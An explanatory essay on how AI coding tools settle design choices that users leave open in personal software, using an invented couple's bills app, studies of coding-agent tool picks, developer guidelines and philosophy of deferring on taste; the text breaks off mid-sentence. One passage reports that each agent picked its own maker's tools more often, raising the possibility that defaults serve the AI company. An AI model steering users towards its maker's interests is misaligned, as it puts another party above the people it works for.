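# Delegating design decisions to AI in personalised software

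## What personalised software is and where an AI makes the choices

Personalised software is software made or altered for one person or a small group of people who know each other. A messaging app with four users, all from one family, is an example. For most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted such software had to be able to program or know somebody who could. With AI systems that write code, a person can now describe a tool in one sentence and be using it the same day.

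But one sentence usually leaves open who can see which entries, what the first screen shows and where the data is stored. Each of these is a design decision, meaning a choice about the behaviour, look or construction of software that could reasonably have gone another way. The AI makes most of these decisions, and the user gets a default, the option that takes effect when the user specifies nothing. So software meant to suit its user can reflect hardly any of the user's own choices. Whether that defeats its purpose depends on why the user made it, and people make such software for different reasons.

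### Why ordinary software has a generic user

Most software serves many people because serving a few used to cost too much. Clay Shirky's *Situated Software* (2004) explained that web applications needed a large audience to pay for servers and good programmers, but much of that expense came from having to handle a large audience. The result is software for a "generic user". In Shirky's view, letting people adjust the settings doesn't make it personal, just as showing your name on the screen doesn't make a cash machine personal.

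His students at New York University were building for a few dozen people they knew. Two groups wrote tools for buying things together, one for restaurant meals and the other for chips and motors. A public website would need prepayment or escrow to guard against people who never pay. The students just made it easy to see who owed money and counted on embarrassment to get people to pay.

Commercial software also has to keep its users coming back. In *my love language is apps*, a product designer called hils says she has spent years building health products around a daily habit, because people tend to abandon an app they don't open every day. Then she had a baby, tried a popular baby tracker and found that "it asked too much of me". If she and her husband missed a day of logging feeds, the app behaved as though they had not fed the baby. She doesn't blame its makers, who have a business to run,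 but using the app meant accepting a decision to expect daily entries that was made for reasons that had little to do with her. Christopher Meiklejohn (2026), in *Software for One*, thinks that when people debate which to-do or finance app is better, they often mean which one fits the way they work.

### What became cheap

Robin Sloan's *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (2020) describes a well-known example of software for one household. The app his family used to swap photos and short videos was closing, so he wrote a replacement for the four of them. It has no login and no screen for managing contacts, since the users never change. He spent about a week on it, roughly half of that on Apple's procedures for getting a program onto a phone. By early 2025 he had added one feature, at his mother's request.

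Sloan could program, and he knew what he was copying from the old app and what he was leaving out. People who make their own software in 2026 may know much less about what is inside it. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Tom Scheinfeldt (2026) describes replacing a swimming log, a recipe collection and a notes app with three apps of his own. He set up the folders and the hosting, told Anthropic's AI model Claude what he wanted, and never looked at the code. In *Vibe anything, fast*, Jan-Lukas Else (2026) explains that he rents a flat from his family and has to produce a proper statement of running costs every year. He had an AI build a small tool that draws up the statement and calculates how much he and his wife must pay or get back.

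Andrew Grush did more of the design himself, as he describes in *Every household management app I tried came up short* (2026). He started with a spreadsheet listing the features he wanted and how he wanted them displayed. His first attempt, a full Android app, went too slowly, so he switched to a web app that he could revise quickly with Claude. Within a month or so, it tracked the family's spending, supplies and cleaning, with a tab for each person's chores.

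Scheinfeldt works by vibe coding, which here means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the running result without reading the code. Wharton Magazine's *building dreams no code required* credits the term to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Others use it more loosely, and Dash (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, applies it to any coding with an AI's help. The narrow sense is more useful here because someone who never reads the code can judge only the decisions that show up when the software is used.

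A generative interface is a screen that an AI composes on request, whereas older software shows screens that a designer laid out in advance. The AI assistant that Mann describes in *Weeknotes*, used during the first week with a newborn, comes close to this. Mann would mention wanting to track the baby's feeds, and a tracking page would appear. Mann reports that this didn't feel like building software. Without a distinct building stage, the user has no obvious point at which to make design choices.

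All of these people are at ease with computers and liked their results enough to write about them, so their accounts are poor evidence about everybody else. Meiklejohn had usable versions of two personal apps after about five hours each, but he says his experience doesn't establish that a non-programmer could do it. Raven, in *if none of your needs or desires are app-shaped*, expects that the vast majority of people will never ask for bespoke software and couldn't specify it if they did. He may well be right that they couldn't specify it, but an AI can now build an app from a thin specification. One contributor to TidBITS's *Decades After HyperCard, AI Is Democratizing Development Again* asked for the simplest possible app to export a medication log and had it in under ten minutes, apart from some time setting up Apple's developer tools. If the people Raven describes do ask for software,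 the AI will make nearly all of the decisions for them.

### An invented household and its one-sentence request

In an invented example, Nadia and Rob live together, and Nadia earns about twice as much as Rob. Rob types, "Make us an app to split our bills and keep track of the chores." A few minutes later they have one. His request leaves at least these fifteen decisions open.

| Kind | Decision | Some reasonable answers |
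|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Main job | Keeping a record; getting people to act |
| Purpose | Scope | Shared bills only; personal spending too |
| Purpose | Money and housework | Two separate lists; one balance in which cleaning offsets rent |
| Behaviour | Who sees what | Both see everything; each can keep some entries private |
| Behaviour | Splitting a bill | Equally; in proportion to income |
| Behaviour | Assigning chores | Fixed owners; alternate weeks; whoever gets there first |
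| Behaviour | Reminders | None; one before the due date; repeated until done |
| Behaviour | A missed chore | Drops off the list; carries over; passes to the other person |
| Appearance | First screen | Who owes what; today's chores; a calendar |
| Appearance | Density | The whole month at a glance; three large items |
| Appearance | Colour | One per person; red for anything late; hardly any |
| Appearance | Wording of a debt | "You owe Nadia £40"; "Nadia has paid £40 more this month" |
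| Construction | Where the data sits | One shared tablet; both phones; a company's server |
| Construction | Signing in | Accounts and passwords; nothing at all |
| Construction | Getting bills in | Typing them; a connection to the bank |

The kinds of decision overlap. In Grush's app, a decision about construction also determined who sees what. The app at first had no way to sync between devices except by exporting and importing a file by hand, so he put it on an old tablet and stuck that to the fridge. This gave the family one shared screen that anybody in the kitchen could read.

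Users also discover the decisions at different times. Nadia and Rob will see the colours immediately. They'll learn what happens to a missed chore when somebody misses one, and they may never find out where the data is stored.

The AI could have asked them some of these questions first. Drawing out a person's preferences through questions, examples or comparisons is called elicitation, and Meiklejohn hopes for roughly this when he imagines asking a computer for help with household money. Unlike Rob, the user in his example explains that their pay is irregular, or that the usual monthly budget makes no sense, and the computer shapes the software around that.

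### The argument that accepting defaults defeats the purpose

The worry about Rob's app can be put as a short argument:

1. Personalised software should suit the particular person or household that uses it.
2. Where a request leaves a choice open, the AI's default reflects what is common among many people.
3. So a household that accepts the defaults gets a mass-market design, which is what it was trying to get away from.

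The claim about defaults is empirical, and it could hold for colours but not bill-splitting, or for one AI system but not another. Even if it holds everywhere, the conclusion is a little hasty, because makers of personalised software often take most of a mass-market design on purpose. Hils advises finding the tool closest to what you want, cloning it and then adjusting it, rather than starting from a blank page. In *Vibe cloning all the things*, Jerod Santo (2026) describes doing this with a video editor he mostly liked. He had Claude copy only the part he used and set it up to work his way. After fifteen minutes of revisions, he had an app that does "exactly" what he wants, which it can do even if very little in it is original.

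"Personalised" can also mean several things. *‘Ask For What You Want’ Is a Key Skill* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes a newer post in which Sloan tells first-time makers that what matters about the app is that it's theirs, that it is "weird and specific", and that it won't change unless they want it to. An app can have one of these qualities without the others, and the argument differs considerably depending on whether the household cares about fit, authorship or control.

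Fit is how closely the software matches what the user would choose after seeing and trying the alternatives, and it has to be judged separately for each decision. Suppose the AI splits every bill equally, but Nadia and Rob would settle on a split by income if they tried both. That default fits badly, and they may live with it for years because it never occurs to them to ask for a change. If the AI also sends one reminder the evening before a bill is due, and they would have picked that themselves, then that default fits well even though it is ordinary. Grush complained that he had to add household supplies by hand in one commercial app, when he wanted to start from a list of common products and modify it. Fit is therefore different from distinctiveness, which is how much a design differs from other people's designs. AI-built websites do tend to look alike, but a common design can still be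 the one a household wants.

It is harder to judge whether software fits when it has two users and only one of them gave the AI instructions. Scheinfeldt thinks AI is at its best when people build for themselves, since they can skip listening to users. He builds apps only for himself and for "people whose needs I know as well as my own". Rob may believe he knows Nadia's needs that well, but a debt shown in red at the top of the screen might suit him and annoy her every morning.

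Authorship is the extent to which the user made the choices that shaped the software. Every unexamined default lowers it, whether or not that default is common. Even if the AI had guessed the couple's tastes perfectly, they still wouldn't have made the choices. Sloan (2026) borrows a phrase for this from Max Kreminski, who wrote about AI tools that let people produce a lot of text "without making a commensurate number of creative decisions". Sloan was thinking of AI-generated 3D worlds, which dazzled him but lost his attention within moments. There is less to express in a bills app than in a story or an imaginary place, so the loss may be smaller.

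Scheinfeldt reports that the game designer Ian Bogost, who has built a dozen or more personal programs with AI, misses the back-and-forth of programming alongside it now that the tools tend to deliver a finished program. Scheinfeldt doesn't miss it and writes, "I just want the app." The two have much the same tools and seem to agree on most of the facts, but they differ over whether making the choices was part of what they wanted.

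How a user gives up a choice also matters. Delegation is giving a decision to someone else while keeping the right to set its aims and overrule it. Rob delegates if he tells the AI that neither of them likes nagging and leaves the reminder schedule to it. Deference is adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because it is theirs. Rob defers if he leans towards a split by income, sees that the AI chose an equal split, and decides that the AI probably knows best. He keeps some authorship of the reminder schedule because its aims are still his, but it's hard to see how he keeps any over the equal split.

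Control is the user's practical ability to change the software. In *Five years of home-cooked apps*, Sloan (2025) ranked "sovereignty" above every other property of such apps, having watched most of the commercial apps on his phone turn into something else. The argument mostly fails for control, because Nadia and Rob can accept an equal split today and still ask for a different one tomorrow, at least if the app is malleable software, which its users can reshape with little effort while using it. The research lab Ink & Switch has championed this kind of software.

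The exceptions mostly depend on how the software is built. If the AI stores the couple's records on a company's server, they depend on that company, and if it builds an iPhone app, they depend on Apple. According to Meiklejohn, Apple's permissions for an app installed with a free account expire after seven days. A test build lasts up to ninety days. Sloan distributes his family's app as a test build. It went from build 26 to build 30 between February 2024 and February 2025 although he changed nothing in it, presumably because he had to replace each build before it expired.

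## What an AI fills in when the user leaves a choice open

Rob never told the AI how to split the bills, and the app splits them equally. Probably nobody at the company that made the AI decided that either. The company trained a model on a huge body of text and code, tuned it on people's judgements and wrote instructions for it. The model then built the app with the tools available to it. Any of these steps can settle a choice the user left open, and they sometimes favour different answers.

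### Patterns in the training data

A language model writes a program piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next given the request and what it has written so far. If the request doesn't mention a font, the model still has to name one, and the most likely names are those that appeared most often in similar code. It then predicts the colours and spacing based partly on that font. The model never has to stop because the user left a choice open.

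Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) reports that asking Claude for a landing page with no further guidance almost always produces the font Inter, a purple gradient on white and very little animation. It calls this "distributional convergence" and explains that, without direction, Claude falls back on the safe designs that dominate the web pages in its training data because they work everywhere and offend nobody. It adds that Claude responds well to direction, and that telling it to avoid Inter improves the result immediately.

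The post promotes a Claude feature meant to fix the problem, and its evidence is a set of before-and-after pictures, with no counts. But a household that rejects the first default may just get another default. According to the post, when Claude is told to avoid the usual fonts, it sometimes settles on another common one, such as Space Grotesk, which is on Anthropic's own sample list of good alternatives.

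Anthropic was writing about appearance, but the equal split may well have come about in the same way, since dividing a total by the number of people is the obvious choice in sample code. This is a guess.

### Tuning on people's judgements

After the first round of training, developers usually tune a model on people's preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer.

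Rewarding a model for winning comparisons could narrow the defaults further. Suppose 60% of the people comparing layouts like a roomy one and 40% like a dense one. A model that imitated them would produce a dense layout 40% of the time. The rewarded model does best by always producing the roomy layout, so the 40% never see what they like unless they ask for it. The method also presumably favours designs that look good at a glance, but Nadia has to look at hers every morning.

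It is hard to tell how much of this happens in practice. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) list RLHF, training data and written instructions among the influences on a coding model's choices, but their method can't separate the effects of each. They suspect that differences in tuning explain some of the disagreements between Claude models that learned from much the same data.

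### What developers tell their models about unstated wishes

AI companies also write down how a model should treat things the user hasn't mentioned. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to "background desiderata", meaning standards a response should meet even though the user hasn't stated them and might not think to. Their example is a programmer who probably wants Claude to stick to the programming language already in use. They also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". Their example here is a user who has already said how a bug should be fixed, but how a couple shares its rent surely counts too.

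They mostly leave Claude to judge when to ask. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. But they also list asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks (jobs the AI carries out by itself over several steps) among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

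Rob's request is ambiguous on at least fifteen points, and Claude could hardly ask about all of them without being annoying, so it has to find the most plausible interpretation of the rest. A programmer's existing code shows Claude which language to use, but Rob has given it only one sentence. Its best guess about what Rob wants is therefore roughly what most people who type that sentence want. As a result, even a model that follows these instructions perfectly will often give the common answer.

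OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover something. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of someone's preferences. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. These changes should make the defaults depend less on a house style and more on information about the person asking. If Rob has spent a year complaining to ChatGPT about notifications, his app should come with fewer reminders. If Nadia has never used ChatGPT, its only information about her is what Rob has mentioned.

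According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version included a guideline that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so OpenAI probably still wants both. A stated assumption is less work for Rob than a question. He can read a line such as "I've assumed you split everything equally" in a second, and he learns from it that there was a choice.

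All of this describes what the companies want. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to it.

### What the platform puts within reach

A product for building software can add its own instructions. According to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, the instructions for Anthropic's design tool, Claude Design, include a fallback for when the user has specified nothing: Helvetica for the text, slightly tinted whites and blacks, and at most two accent colours. Somebody presumably chose this default deliberately, whereas the purple gradient may not have been a deliberate choice.

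Other instructions have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* plugin activates automatically when a user asks Claude for an interface. It steers Claude away from system fonts and stock components and towards asymmetric layouts and unexpected font pairings. The result should be more distinctive, but it could easily suit Nadia and Rob less well, since they mainly want to read what they owe each other.

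Ready-made parts can affect what an app does as well as how it looks. Anthropic also has a skill (a file of instructions that Claude loads when a task calls for it) for building more elaborate apps. It tells Claude to use React, a common way of structuring web apps, with Tailwind CSS for styling and shadcn/ui for components such as buttons and forms. When Anthropic staff asked for a task manager without this skill, Claude built a working but very minimal one. The version built with the skill also let users give each new task a category and a due date. If Rob's app gets due dates this way, it also has to handle late chores somehow, and he never asked for a rule about that.

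The computer an AI works on may also affect its choices. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a cloud environment with certain languages and database software already installed. He expects this to nudge Codex towards those tools, though he hasn't isolated the effect. By contrast, the main instructions for Codex and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, don't list any preferred frameworks. Claude Code is instructed to copy the existing project's conventions and libraries, but a new project has none, and Ong argues that the choice then depends on the training data.

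Companies that sell developer tools also try to influence the choice. Vercel, which hosts websites, publishes more than 40 rules for React that a developer can install for several coding agents with one command. A developer can override much of this influence with one line in a project's configuration file, but people who never open the project's files are unlikely to know that they could.

### Which tools coding agents pick

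Ong and Vikati tried to measure some of these defaults. Their firm, Amplifying, sells private versions of its benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it gains if those companies worry about what AI agents pick. It has also published the prompts and raw responses, which lets others check the counts.

Ong and Vikati set up four new software projects and gave Claude Code 100 open-ended prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use". The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, with five phrasings for each, and none named a product. They used three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), ran everything three times and reset the project after each prompt. Not every category suited every project, and they collected 2,430 responses in total. Claude was then able to extract the main tool from 2,073 of them. When the researchers checked 50 of these extractions by hand, about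 85% were accurate.

The most concentrated categories appear below, along with two where Claude Code's most common choice was to write the thing itself.

| What the prompt asked for | Most common pick | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release of new code | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 (94%) |
| Taking payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 (91%) |
| Buttons, forms and other interface parts | shadcn/ui | 64 of 71 (90%) |
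| Hosting | Vercel | 86 of 112 (77%), and every time for the JavaScript web apps |
| Switching features on for some users only | Custom code | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Signing in | Custom code | 52 of 109 (48%) |

Ong and Vikati's headline finding is that custom code was the most common pick overall, with 252 of the 2,073. This is true but a bit misleading, because custom code could be picked in any category, and was picked in 12, while GitHub Actions could be picked in only one. Ong has written that custom code was the top pick in 12 of the 20 categories, but by the study's figures it came first in three: the two in the table and, narrowly, live updates. The researchers reviewed 50 of the custom-code responses and judged about 80% genuine.

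Even custom code can follow a common design. In the Python project, Claude Code wrote its own sign-in system in every response with an identifiable choice, using the same standard techniques. A household could get unique code that implements the same design decision as every other household's.

The argument that accepting defaults defeats the purpose assumes that defaults reflect what is common among many people, which these results only partly support. Redux, a long-established tool for managing an app's data, got none of the 88 picks in its category despite its market position. Newer models also favoured newer tools. For connecting one of the projects to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, which dates from 2019, 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, which dates from 2022. So defaults may reflect what programmers have been writing about lately more than what most of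 them use. The tools picked most often have therefore probably changed since early 2026.

Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of choosing in only 136 of the 2,430 responses, or just under 6%. It asked most often about switching features on for some users and about background work, where the right answer depends heavily on details such as expected volume.

The study used a developer's prompts, which at least mentioned the database, while Rob's prompt doesn't. Of the four projects, the closest to his app is probably a browser app for managing invoices. In that project, 70% of the database picks were Supabase, a service that combines a hosted database with sign-in and file storage, and every hosting pick was Vercel. If the AI built Rob's app that way, one company would hold the couple's records and another would host the app, and Rob might not have heard of either. The study didn't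 cover bill-splitting or who sees what, and a bad default there would probably bother the couple more.

Amplifying followed this in March 2026 with *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, which compared two companies' agents. The firm put 60 prompts in 12 categories to Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3, across five projects, and analysed 1,452 picks. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. But these favourites often came first with only a small share of the picks. For example, custom code was the top choice for managing a website's content with 24% of Codex's picks and 33% of Claude Code's.

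Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 11% of its responses in the first study and for 33% of its picks in the second, so the overall rate evidently depends a lot on which categories and projects a study includes.

In the comparison, each agent also picked a tool owned by its own maker more often than the other agent did. OpenAI had bought Statsig, a service for testing and switching features, and Codex picked it 27% of the time while Claude Code never did. Anthropic had bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code picked it 63% of the time against Codex's 13%, based on only 30 responses from each. Amplifying cautions that these are correlations and that differences in documentation or training data could produce the same pattern. If ownership does play a part, some defaults serve the AI company's interests, much as the daily logging in hils's baby tracker served its makers'.

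### When designs might converge

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, turned to the designs that users do see, and asked when in the process they might become alike. They reviewed 63 sources, of which 50 were blog posts, forum threads and the like, and tried out six tools. From this they divided vibe coding into stages:

0. The user chooses a tool.
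1. The user describes what they want.
2. The model writes the code, making assumptions about whatever the description lacks.
3. The platform shows the result.
4. The user asks for changes, and the model revises.
5. The user publishes the site, if they want to.

The assumptions enter at stage 2, but Shin and colleagues see the greatest risk at stages 1 and 4, where the user and the model in effect negotiate over the design. A vague description leaves many choices to the model, and a user who asks for no changes accepts them. Of the six tools, only Replit asked for more detail when the prompt was too short. ChatGPT Canvas and Vercel's tool v0 produced a finished page first and described it afterwards.

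The paper's main example is a request for a website for a Japanese retail chain. Earlier research, some of it by one of the paper's authors, had found that Japanese web pages tend to be dense with information. The models instead produced a minimalist page with plenty of white space and justified it as a Japanese cultural preference. A user unfamiliar with Japanese web design would have received a generic layout and a false reason to keep it.

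This is a single illustration in a paper that analyses risks. Shin and colleagues didn't generate a large set of sites and measure how similar they were. A dense page would only have replaced a worldwide average with a national one. People within a country also disagree about interfaces, so a couple in Osaka might like the white space.

Web design was converging long before an AI could build a site, as Shin and colleagues accept. Frameworks such as Bootstrap and Tailwind CSS gave developers the same ready-made styles, and many sites came to look alike as a result. So AI didn't cause all of the sameness, and it would be wrong to compare Rob's app with a wholly original design, because if he had built it by hand ten years ago, he might well have started from Bootstrap and kept its buttons.

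Someone building an app with Bootstrap still had to decide who could see which entries, but an AI makes that decision too if the user leaves it open. The person using Bootstrap also knew they were using it. Shin and colleagues argue that people who vibe code tend to think they have limitless flexibility, while the model keeps reusing familiar patterns. This is partly because frameworks like Bootstrap had already made websites more alike, and models learned from those websites. In Ong and Vikati's study, Claude Code picked Tailwind, another framework, for 68% of styling choices.

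Shin and colleagues don't make the direct comparison needed to tell whether AI has made websites more alike than templates already had. Even if it has, Nadia and Rob might not mind. If their app works like every other bills app, Nadia can find the right button without asking Rob where he put it.

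## Whether to defer to an AI on matters of taste

Suppose the AI gives Nadia and Rob's app a dense first screen in muted greens. Rob would have picked something roomier and brighter. But he has never designed anything, and the AI has learned from a vast number of web pages, so he decides it's probably right. Rob has deferred to the AI. He could instead have delegated the screen to it and stayed ready to overrule the result.

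People defer to doctors and mechanics all the time, and few think worse of them for it. Many philosophers think taste is different.

### Reasons to defer

The simplest reason is that the AI may be the better designer:

1. The AI judges designs more reliably than Rob does.
2. Anyone who wants the right answer should adopt the judgement of whoever is more reliable.
3. So Rob should adopt the AI's judgement of his app.

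Some opponents of deference accept that taste has right answers, though one could oppose deference by denying this. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen holds that aesthetic judgements can be correct or incorrect and that experts are often more reliable about them, but he still thinks people shouldn't defer.

The premise about reliability is the weaker one. The AI may well know better than Rob whether grey text is readable on a phone in sunlight, since the answer hardly depends on the user. But whether the screen suits Nadia and Rob does depend on them, and the AI has only one sentence to go on. A dense screen that designers admire could still be wrong for Nadia. The AI may not even have used its knowledge to make the choice, since a default can simply be the most likely next output.

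Even if Rob would choose better than the AI, choosing may not be the best use of his time. His request left at least fifteen decisions open, and discussing each for ten minutes would take the couple two and a half hours. For many of those decisions, the improvement wouldn't be worth ten minutes, so they should accept the AI's choice. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* cites Alfred North Whitehead's remark that society advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

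This seems right for many choices, but it only supports letting the AI choose. It gives Rob no reason to believe the AI chose well. He can accept the muted greens to save time, still think they're dull, and ask for something brighter when they start to annoy him. If he deferred to the AI's taste, he would talk himself out of thinking they're dull and so wouldn't ask for the change.

A different argument starts from the idea that there may be no preference for the AI to override:

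1. Deferring costs people something only if it overrides a preference they have.
2. On many design questions, people have no preference until somebody makes them choose.
3. So deferring on those questions costs them nothing.

Companies hoped to customise offers by learning what each customer wanted. In 2005, Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, objected that customers often construct their preferences on the spot, so there may be nothing stable to learn. He also distinguished having clear preferences from knowing what they are. People who know they have no clear preference are good candidates for advice, but those who wrongly think they have one may insist on something they won't enjoy.

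Simonson's point about preferences is plausible, but deferring to the AI could still leave Nadia with a design that fits her badly. She may have no opinion today about showing debts in red but a strong one after seeing it every morning for three weeks, and fit depends on the later opinion. The argument for deferring is stronger if the couple would come to prefer whichever design they started with, whether a calendar or a list. Either would then fit them about equally well, so accepting the AI's choice wouldn't give them a worse fit, though they still wouldn't have made the choice themselves.

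People without clear preferences might also find an offer more attractive just because it is called customised, as Simonson suggested in 2005. His later research counts against this, at least for advertising. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports his finding that consumers are sceptical of the personalised offers they receive. Rob asked for his app and nobody is using it to sell him anything, so he may be less sceptical when the AI tells him it designed the screen around the two of them.

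Finally, people already hand matters of taste to professionals. A couple who hire an architect don't seem to lose their autonomy, and Nadia and Rob shouldn't lose theirs if the AI does the same kind of job. Architects ask their clients how they live, and tailors have customers try the jacket on before finishing it. The clients are delegating because they set the aims and can reject the result. Rob's request is more like phoning a tailor and ordering "a suit" without giving any details or having a fitting.

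Clients also tend to have reasons for their trust, such as having seen the architect's other houses. Nguyen calls this indirect autonomy, where you accept somebody's judgement but understand why they deserve trust. Direct autonomy requires you to understand the reasons for the judgement itself. Rob has some indirect autonomy if he has used three other apps that this AI designed and liked them all, but hardly any if he trusts it because it sounds confident.

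The AI does have one advantage over the architect, which is that its designs are easier to change. Moving a wall is expensive, but Rob can have a new first screen in a minute. He and Nadia can therefore use the first month with the app to try the design and adjust it, as long as they remember that it is untested until then.

### Why taste might require your own judgement

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, and neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he changes his mind of his own accord. For Kant, a judgement of taste has to be the person's own, so if the poet had given in earlier, he would only have been repeating his critics' judgement, even if they were right.

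Richard Wollheim named a related idea the "acquaintance principle" in 1980. It holds that a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the thing, and that people can pass such judgements to each other only within very narrow limits. On this view, Rob can't judge the green screen from the AI's description of it.

That is a fairly weak objection to accepting an AI's design, because Rob only has to open the app to experience it, and Nadia can't avoid experiencing the screen. To follow the principle, they need to do little more than avoid approving a look from a written plan.

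Nguyen thinks the debate has focused too much on acquaintance and neglected autonomy, by which he means reaching the conclusion through your own efforts. He invents two people to show the difference. Brandon takes an audio tour at every museum he visits. He looks at the paintings it covers, finds each detail it describes, and accepts its assessment only once he can see the quality for himself. He never looks for anything else, and he treats all art this way. Kate watches a lot of films and thinks hard about them, but she sometimes condemns a film she hasn't seen based on the studio's other work.

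Kate breaks the acquaintance principle and Brandon doesn't, yet Nguyen thinks Kate's aesthetic life is going well, apart from the odd overreach. Nguyen thinks Brandon's is impoverished because, although he looks for himself, he doesn't decide where to look.

Brandon seems to be in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI's design with the AI's commentary beside it. Suppose the AI tells Rob that muted greens make a screen about money feel calmer. Rob looks at the greens, finds them calming, and approves. He has had the experience Wollheim asks for. But the AI chose what he should look for, and he may never have asked himself whether he wants his bills to feel calm.

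Nguyen explains what is missing by comparing appreciation to a game:

1. People who appreciate something try to judge it correctly, but mainly for the sake of the looking, comparing and rethinking involved.
2. Deferring gives them a judgement without those activities.
3. So deferring defeats the point of appreciation.

The comparison relies on the difference between the goal of an activity and the reason for doing it. When Nguyen and his spouse play board games, both try to win, but neither reads strategy guides in private, because a lopsided contest would be dull. Winning is their goal during the game, but they play for the struggle. Nguyen calls this striving play, as opposed to achievement play, where people play for the win or for what it brings them. Someone who defers about a painting, like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line, reaches the goal but misses the activity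 that was the reason for pursuing it.

This also explains why appreciation has to aim at correctness even though correctness isn't its purpose. People who could say whatever they liked about a painting would have no reason to study it closely. Nguyen compares this to the rule in climbing against pulling on the rope. Climbers who could pull on it would make the same movements on every cliff, so the rule makes them pay attention to the rock.

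Nguyen's account fits how people use each other's opinions. They will watch a film because a critic recommends it, but they won't adopt the critic's verdict without watching. Someone who found an album dull has a reason to listen again if a friend with a good ear praises it, but not yet a reason to call it brilliant. Recommendations and disagreements lead people to engage further with a work, whereas they stop engaging when they defer. Nguyen later adds in *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023) that expert opinions on art are perfectly usable, but that we avoid relying on them because we have adopted a social norm against it, much as players accept the rules of a game.

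Rob could treat the AI the same way. If it keeps recommending a dense screen as easier to use, he can try one for a week and then decide for himself.

### From paintings to a bills app

This argument is harder to apply to software that people use for a purpose. Nguyen limits his account to appreciation and makes an exception for art history. A historian tracing how a style spread sometimes ought to defer to other people's judgements, because the historian needs the facts. A household that wants its rent paid on time is in a similar position. If the AI's reminders work, Nadia and Rob lose nothing by never having thought about them.

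Some people, apparently including Ian Bogost, make software partly for the sake of making it. Nguyen's discussion of board games suggests a way to identify them, which is to ask whether they would press a button that instantly produced the same app they would have made in a weekend. Tom Scheinfeldt, who just wants the app, would surely press it. Anyone who hesitates is at least partly a striving player, and Nguyen's argument applies to them even if they are making a bills app.

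Appreciating a thing is also different from designing it. Nguyen writes about people who judge finished works, and someone can study a chair carefully without designing any of it. So even if the app rewards close attention, Rob can let the AI design it and still appreciate it for himself.

That attention may be more worthwhile with tools than the comparison with art history suggests. *Aesthetic Experience as Interaction* argues that what people do with a thing is what makes aesthetic experience distinctive, against the common view that such experience is detached from practical life. If that's right, the feel of ticking off a chore could be as much an aesthetic experience as looking at a painting. Rob should then trust his own sense of how the app feels in use over the AI's account of it, though he still has no particular reason to design the tick himself.

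The app's most important choices are not matters of taste. Because Nadia's and Rob's incomes are so unequal, whether to split bills equally or by income is a question of fairness. According to Nguyen, deferring outright to a moral expert also seems deeply wrong to people, but he thinks morality leaves more room for guidance than art does. He would be relieved if philosophers settled the major moral questions with convincing arguments, but rather sad if scholars settled every question about James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

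By that standard, the AI may argue for a split by income, and Nadia and Rob may accept it if the argument persuades them both. But they shouldn't adopt the equal split just because the AI picked it. This objection is stronger than the one about the greens, since it holds even if they'd hate the conversation. It also applies to Rob alone, because although he can defer about his own taste, he can't defer on Nadia's behalf about what is fair to her.

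Cosmos Institute makes a broader objection, covering tools as well as art. It defines autonomy as a capacity to deliberate well, learn from experience and act on your own judgement, and argues that people keep this capacity only by using it. It sorts technologies by their effect on judgement. Some extend a person's abilities or arrange the available options, but leave the judging to the person. Others simulate judgement by producing candidate answers, so people choose among these instead of coming up with their own. Others replace judgement by acting on the person's behalf.

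The same AI can do several of these for the couple. Rob is selecting if he asks for three first screens and picks one, but the AI has replaced him if it decides what happens to a missed chore and he never finds out. Cosmos Institute considers replacement the more troubling, although it acknowledges that autopilot made flying safer and left pilots with a supervisory role. Its objection also depends heavily on how much people defer. Rob loses very little practice in deliberating by deferring about one bills app, and Brandon's case is sad only because he treats all art that way. Whether people lose skill as such choices add up is a separate, empirical question.

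### What people pay to decide for themselves

Experiments can't settle whether people should value choosing for themselves, but they can show whether people do, and how much.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves, using only monetary stakes. Each principal started with the right to make a decision and could hand it over to an agent. Whoever made the decision chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing over the decision. At that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

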